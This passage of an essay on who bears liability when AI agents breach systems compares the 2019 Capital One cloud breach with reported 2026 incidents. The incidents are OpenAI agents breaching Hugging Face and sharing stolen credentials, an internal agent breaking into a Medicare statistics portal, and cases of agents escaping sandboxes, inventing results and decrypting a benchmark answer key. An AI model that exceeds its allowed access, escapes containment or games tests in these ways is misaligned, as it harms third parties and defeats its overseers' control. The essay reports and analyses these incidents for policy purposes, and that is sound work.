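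OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot", arguing that capable agents can now get around technical controls, cooperate through unapproved channels and take dangerous actions that no person directed. One of the outside investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, agrees and adds that it might be the last such warning. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) say that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents improve.

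The view that the breach was a warning shot seems right about the threat. An ordinary isolation failure stays harmless until an attacker finds it, which often takes years, as it did for many owners of machines with IMDSv1. In this case the attacker was the workload itself, which was inside from the start and looked for a flaw because its task was too hard. The breach could happen without anyone wanting to harm Hugging Face.

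Other companies' agents have behaved in related ways. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has collected 44 cases from the big AI companies, including escapes from tests, invented results and actions that users had not wanted. Anthropic has reported that Claude escaped a sandbox to finish a task and decrypted the answer key to a benchmark. Those reports don't involve hundreds of agents sharing stolen credentials, but they aren't evidence that Claude would have stopped sooner if given the same tools and impossible tasks, and a message board full of encouragement.

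## Who is responsible when a limit is missing?

Capital One paid an $80 million fine for the 2019 breach and appears to have paid all of a $190 million settlement with the people whose data Thompson took. Amazon paid no fine and probably nothing towards the settlement, although only Amazon could have made the metadata service stricter for every customer. An agent often involves more companies than a cloud machine does. Each company can assume that another will set a missing limit, and few rules yet specify which one must set it.

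### Who paid for the Capital One breach

Cloud providers sell their services under a model they call "shared responsibility". In AWS's version, AWS secures the buildings, hardware and software behind its services, and the customer secures what it puts there, including its data, firewall settings and role permissions. By this division, the bank was at fault for the misconfigured firewall and for the role that could read card applications.

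The metadata service fits badly into the division of responsibility between AWS and its customers. AWS designs and runs it, but the customer's software uses it on the customer's machine. Since November 2019 customers have been able to refuse the old kind of request, so AWS can treat that choice as the customer's responsibility. AWS offered no stricter version when Thompson copied the data in March 2019.

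In October 2019, US senators Ron Wyden and Elizabeth Warren asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to investigate Amazon. They argued in their letter, summarised in Wyden's *Wyden and Warren to FTC*, that Amazon "shares some responsibility" for the theft and that failing to secure its services against SSRF might be an unfair business practice. SecureWorld quotes their complaint that Amazon kept selling "defective" services years after its competitors had addressed the problem.

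An Amazon spokesperson called the claim baseless. According to Law Street Media, the spokesperson said the intruder had attacked a misconfigured Capital One firewall and that SSRF was only one of many later steps. That order of events may be right, but the senators were asking why the SSRF step had worked. AWS released IMDSv2 the following month. The FTC does not appear to have brought a case.

In August 2020 Capital One's regulator, the OCC (2020), fined the bank $80 million for moving important systems to the cloud without first setting up effective risk assessment, and for correcting the deficiencies too slowly. Fox Rothschild's *Capital One Fined 80M for Shoddy Public Cloud Security* (2020), a law firm's summary, adds that the OCC faulted the bank's network security controls. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *OCC Imposes $80 Million Penalty in Connection With Bank Data Breach* (2020), this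 was the first significant penalty on a bank over a data breach.

The OCC mainly supervises banks, so its fine was unlikely to settle how much Amazon was to blame. In August 2019, US Representatives Nydia Velázquez and Katie Porter had suggested that financial regulators consider designating AWS, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud as systemically important.

Customers did sue Amazon. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Order and Judgment Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2022) records that the courts combined more than 60 lawsuits into one case against both companies. The claims included negligence and breach of contract. The judge dismissed some claims in September 2020, and in July 2021 Amazon asked the judge to rule in its favour on the rest without a trial.

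The parties agreed to settle in December 2021, before the judge had decided, so no court ruled on whether a cloud provider is liable for an unsafe default. Even the bank's duty was in dispute, because Capital One denied that it owed the plaintiffs a duty of care under Virginia law. The federal court put this question to the Virginia Supreme Court, which declined to take it.

Sources disagree about what Amazon paid. Violation Tracker, a database of corporate penalties, states that Amazon and Capital One agreed to pay $190 million together without disclosing the split, and it assumes $95 million each. But according to American Banker's *Capital One settles class action cyber lawsuit for 190 million*, the plaintiffs settled with Capital One, which had already set aside the full amount. MLex's *Capital One, plaintiffs suing over 2019 data breach reach $190 million settlement* (2022) also says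 the settlement required Capital One to pay. Only Capital One agreed to change its security practices. It very probably paid the full amount, though a private arrangement with Amazon might not appear in these records. Both companies denied liability.

The settlement fund came to less than $2 for each of the 98 million people it covered, and their lawyers asked for a third of it. People who could trace losses to the breach could claim up to $25,000. The fine and the settlement together cost Capital One $270 million. The bank could correct its own firewall afterward, but it could not change the metadata service for Thompson's other victims.

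### Who controls an agent's limits?

For an agent that a company runs in the cloud, four roles cover most of the controls.

| Role | What it controls | Why others can't easily make up for a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training and refusals | Customers can't retrain a commercial model |
| Product builder | The harness, including its checks and permission prompts | Users may not know which actions skip the checks |
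| Cloud provider | Default settings for machines, networks and credentials | Each customer would have to check every machine |
| Deploying organisation | Permissions, destinations and data | Suppliers don't know what the task needs |

One company often fills several roles. Anthropic trains Claude and builds Claude Code, while the developer who installs it controls the computer and its credentials. When Claude Cowork runs on Anthropic's servers, Anthropic also supplies most of the environment, and the customer mainly decides which data and tools to connect. Microsoft builds Azure SRE Agent and also runs the cloud that the agent repairs. A company that fills several roles cannot blame a supplier for a gap between the layers it controls, but it can close the gap in whichever layer is easiest to change.

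Separate companies can use contracts to shift the risk. Under OpenAI's December 2024 terms of use, users had to check whether output was accurate and suitable before relying on it, with human review where appropriate. The terms capped OpenAI's liability at the greater of $100 or what the user had paid for the service in the previous twelve months. Business users also had to cover OpenAI's losses from third-party claims over their use of the service.

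A duty to review output makes sense for a chatbot's answer, which does nothing until somebody uses it. But an agent's action may take effect before anybody can review it. Permission prompts let customers review actions in advance, though users approve nearly all of them.

Suppliers pass duties to users more precisely in product documentation, such as in warnings about the limits of Claude Code's sandbox and the Fetch server's access to internal addresses. These warnings help a company with a security team. A user without one may not know what an internal address is, and the supplier could have blocked those addresses for everyone.

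Official guidance also tends to put the work on the customer. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, the six-agency guidance that Australia led in 2026, is about organisations that adopt agents, and its warning about excessive privileges concerns a control those organisations set. The advice is sensible because nobody else can set that control for them, but they can't follow it for a default they don't know exists.

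### The Medicare portal

A company cannot use a contract or a warning to pass a duty to someone who never dealt with it. On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament.

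OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government body. It then found a flaw in the portal of another government agency, Services Australia, and retrieved both public and non-public data. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

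OpenAI told the agency that the agent had read parts of the server's program files and settings and created a small test file. The company found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records, personal information or credentials. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

Services Australia was not told about the breach for 83 days. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, after a review of billions of training and evaluation runs, but did not email the agency until 10 September. The email went to an address meant for tips from the public, and agency staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived.

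On 24 July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the government's cyber security agency, published a notice about the risks of AI agents in response to the Hugging Face breach. The agency had no way of knowing that an OpenAI agent had entered an Australian government system five weeks earlier. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), dated 28 September, OpenAI apologised for both the unauthorised access and its response.

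OpenAI had trained the model, run it without the usual safeguards, set its task and given it access to the web. Services Australia controlled only its portal, where a flaw let an outsider give the server instructions without an account. A human attacker could presumably have used the same flaw, so the agency had good reason to fix it whatever OpenAI did.

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* assigns work to both government agencies and AI developers. It concludes that agencies should reduce old technology and put fewer systems on the internet where possible. It also finds the timing and method of OpenAI's first disclosure inadequate, and argues that developers are best placed to see how their models behave. This mattered here because OpenAI held the records of what its agent had done. While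 OpenAI waited to send the disclosure, the flaw presumably stayed open to anyone else who found it.

### What current rules require

Australia is planning rules aimed at developers. Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) reported the plans on 10 November, when the government also accepted the review's 18 recommendations. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the planned regulator could impose significant penalties on companies that breach mandatory safety and security duties, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report incidents quickly.

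None of this is law yet, though the government intends to introduce a bill in 2027. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) points out that the recommendation on mandatory reporting only asks the government to "consider" it.

Another recommendation is to explore a "failure to prevent" offence. It would apply to a company that develops a harmful model without taking reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Australia's existing offence of unauthorised access to data requires that a person intended the access and knew it was unauthorised, which is hard to prove when a model breaks in on its own during a research task. Bot Mutiny, citing the Guardian, reports that OpenAI will not face criminal penalties over the portal.

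Much would depend on the meaning of "reasonable steps". OpenAI controlled every layer in the Medicare case, so it could have taken steps in any of them. A developer that publishes an open-weight model does not control the harness, and a customer can retrain the model to refuse less. Under a broad reading of the offence, that developer would be responsible even when other people had removed the limits.

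The United States has no comparable federal plan in force. In February 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, published a concept paper proposing a project on the identity and authorisation of AI agents. The project would look at how a company can tell agents apart, decide what each may do and record on whose behalf it acted. If something went wrong, such records would make it easier to establish who had granted a permission. Private companies can ignore NIST's guidance unless a law or contract makes it binding.

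Since 1 January 2026, a California law known as AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing as a defense in civil cases that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law covers most of the roles in the table, but doesn't divide the blame among them. Defendants can still argue that they did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was at fault.

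The EU's revised Product Liability Directive goes further for products on sale. It counts software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove a defect, damage and a link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts must consider relevant cybersecurity requirements when deciding whether a product is defective. The manufacturer cannot use its terms of service to exclude this liability or reduce what it owes because a third party, such as an attacker, contributed to the damage.

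Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it applies only to products that reach the market after that date. Only individuals can claim under it, so Hugging Face and Services Australia could not have used it. Claims can cover injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that the claimant doesn't use for work. Copying data without damaging it seems to fall outside the directive, which would exclude much of what happened at Capital One.

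The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets duties that apply even if no one is harmed. From 11 December 2027, when most of the Act takes effect, manufacturers will have to supply software and connected devices with a secure default configuration, except for some products made to order for a business. This rule addresses the kind of mistake AWS made when it left IMDSv1 on. But the Act covers a cloud service only if it supports a product in particular ways, so it probably would not have applied to the metadata service. It is more likely to cover a coding agent that a developer installs on a laptop.

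The Act's reporting duties started earlier, on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer must give the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is exploiting a flaw in its product or that a severe incident has affected the product's security. OpenAI took at least 29 days to email Services Australia after documenting the breach, but it is unclear whether the duty would have applied, because the flaw was in someone else's website and the agent was not on sale.

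Both EU laws have a gap because they mostly depend on a company putting a product on the market, but OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face and the Medicare portal during internal work. California's law has no such condition, and the offence under discussion in Australia would not need one either.

### Should whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply pay for it?

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that whoever could have prevented an accident most cheaply should generally bear its cost. That party then has a reason to prevent any accident that costs less to prevent than to suffer, and society spends less on prevention overall.

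Suppose 10,000 customers use a cloud service with an unsafe default. Checking for it costs each customer $3,000, or $30 million in total, and 1,000 of them then spend $5,000 each to update old software. Protecting everyone this way costs $35 million. If the provider instead makes the default safe for $5 million, the same 1,000 customers still need their updates, but nobody else has to do anything, and the total falls to $10 million.

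These numbers are invented, but the saving has a real counterpart in the many machines that still accepted IMDSv1 without using it.

By the same reasoning, Capital One was responsible for the firewall's permissions. AWS would have had to study the bank's software to learn which storage the firewall needed, while the bank's engineers could find out by asking a colleague. A single breach can therefore involve two missing limits, each of which a different company could have set most easily. A rule that makes one company pay for the whole loss would excuse the other.

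The usual objection is that deployers will take less care if their suppliers pay for losses. Suppose narrowing a role costs a company $50,000 and reduces its expected loss from $400,000 to $100,000. A company that bears its own losses saves $300,000, so it should narrow the role. If the cloud provider reimburses 90% of any loss, the company saves only $30,000, less than the work costs, and will probably leave the role as it is.

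That is a strong objection to making suppliers pay for careless permissions, but a weaker objection to making them pay for defaults. AWS's customers already bore their own losses, and Capital One's were large and well known. Yet few customers had turned off IMDSv1 by the time the court approved Capital One's settlement in September 2022, so the prospect of a similar bill evidently did not make most of them check.

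The objection is stronger for agents in one respect, because users often loosen the limits themselves, for example by running Claude Code in the mode that skips permission checks. If Anthropic had to pay for all the damage in those sessions, it might remove the mode, even for people who use it safely inside a virtual machine.

It seems better to hold each company to a reasonable standard for the controls it sets. A supplier would be liable for an unsafe default, and a customer for turning off a safe one or granting a permission that the task didn't need. Neither could avoid liability by pointing out that the other's control would also have stopped the harm, an argument that both Amazon and Capital One could have made in 2019. Courts would still have to decide difficult cases, such as when a safe default is so inconvenient that the supplier could expect most people to turn it off.

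The objection hardly applies to the Medicare case. Services Australia already needed to protect its portal from human attackers, and it could not have bargained with OpenAI over an agent it had never heard of. OpenAI could supervise its own agents, while otherwise every website owner would have had to prepare for them. The agent needed the web for its research, so OpenAI could not have disconnected it, but OpenAI could have monitored it for attempts to break in.

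Rules for reporting are harder to get right. OpenAI discovered the breach by searching its own records, and a company that expects punishment for whatever it finds has a reason not to search. The Australian review recommends exploring legal protections for companies that report incidents and near misses, similar to existing limits on how the government may use what victims of cyber attacks tell it. Protecting the reports would encourage companies to search. If the protection also covered liability for the harm, a company could avoid that liability by reporting the breach first.
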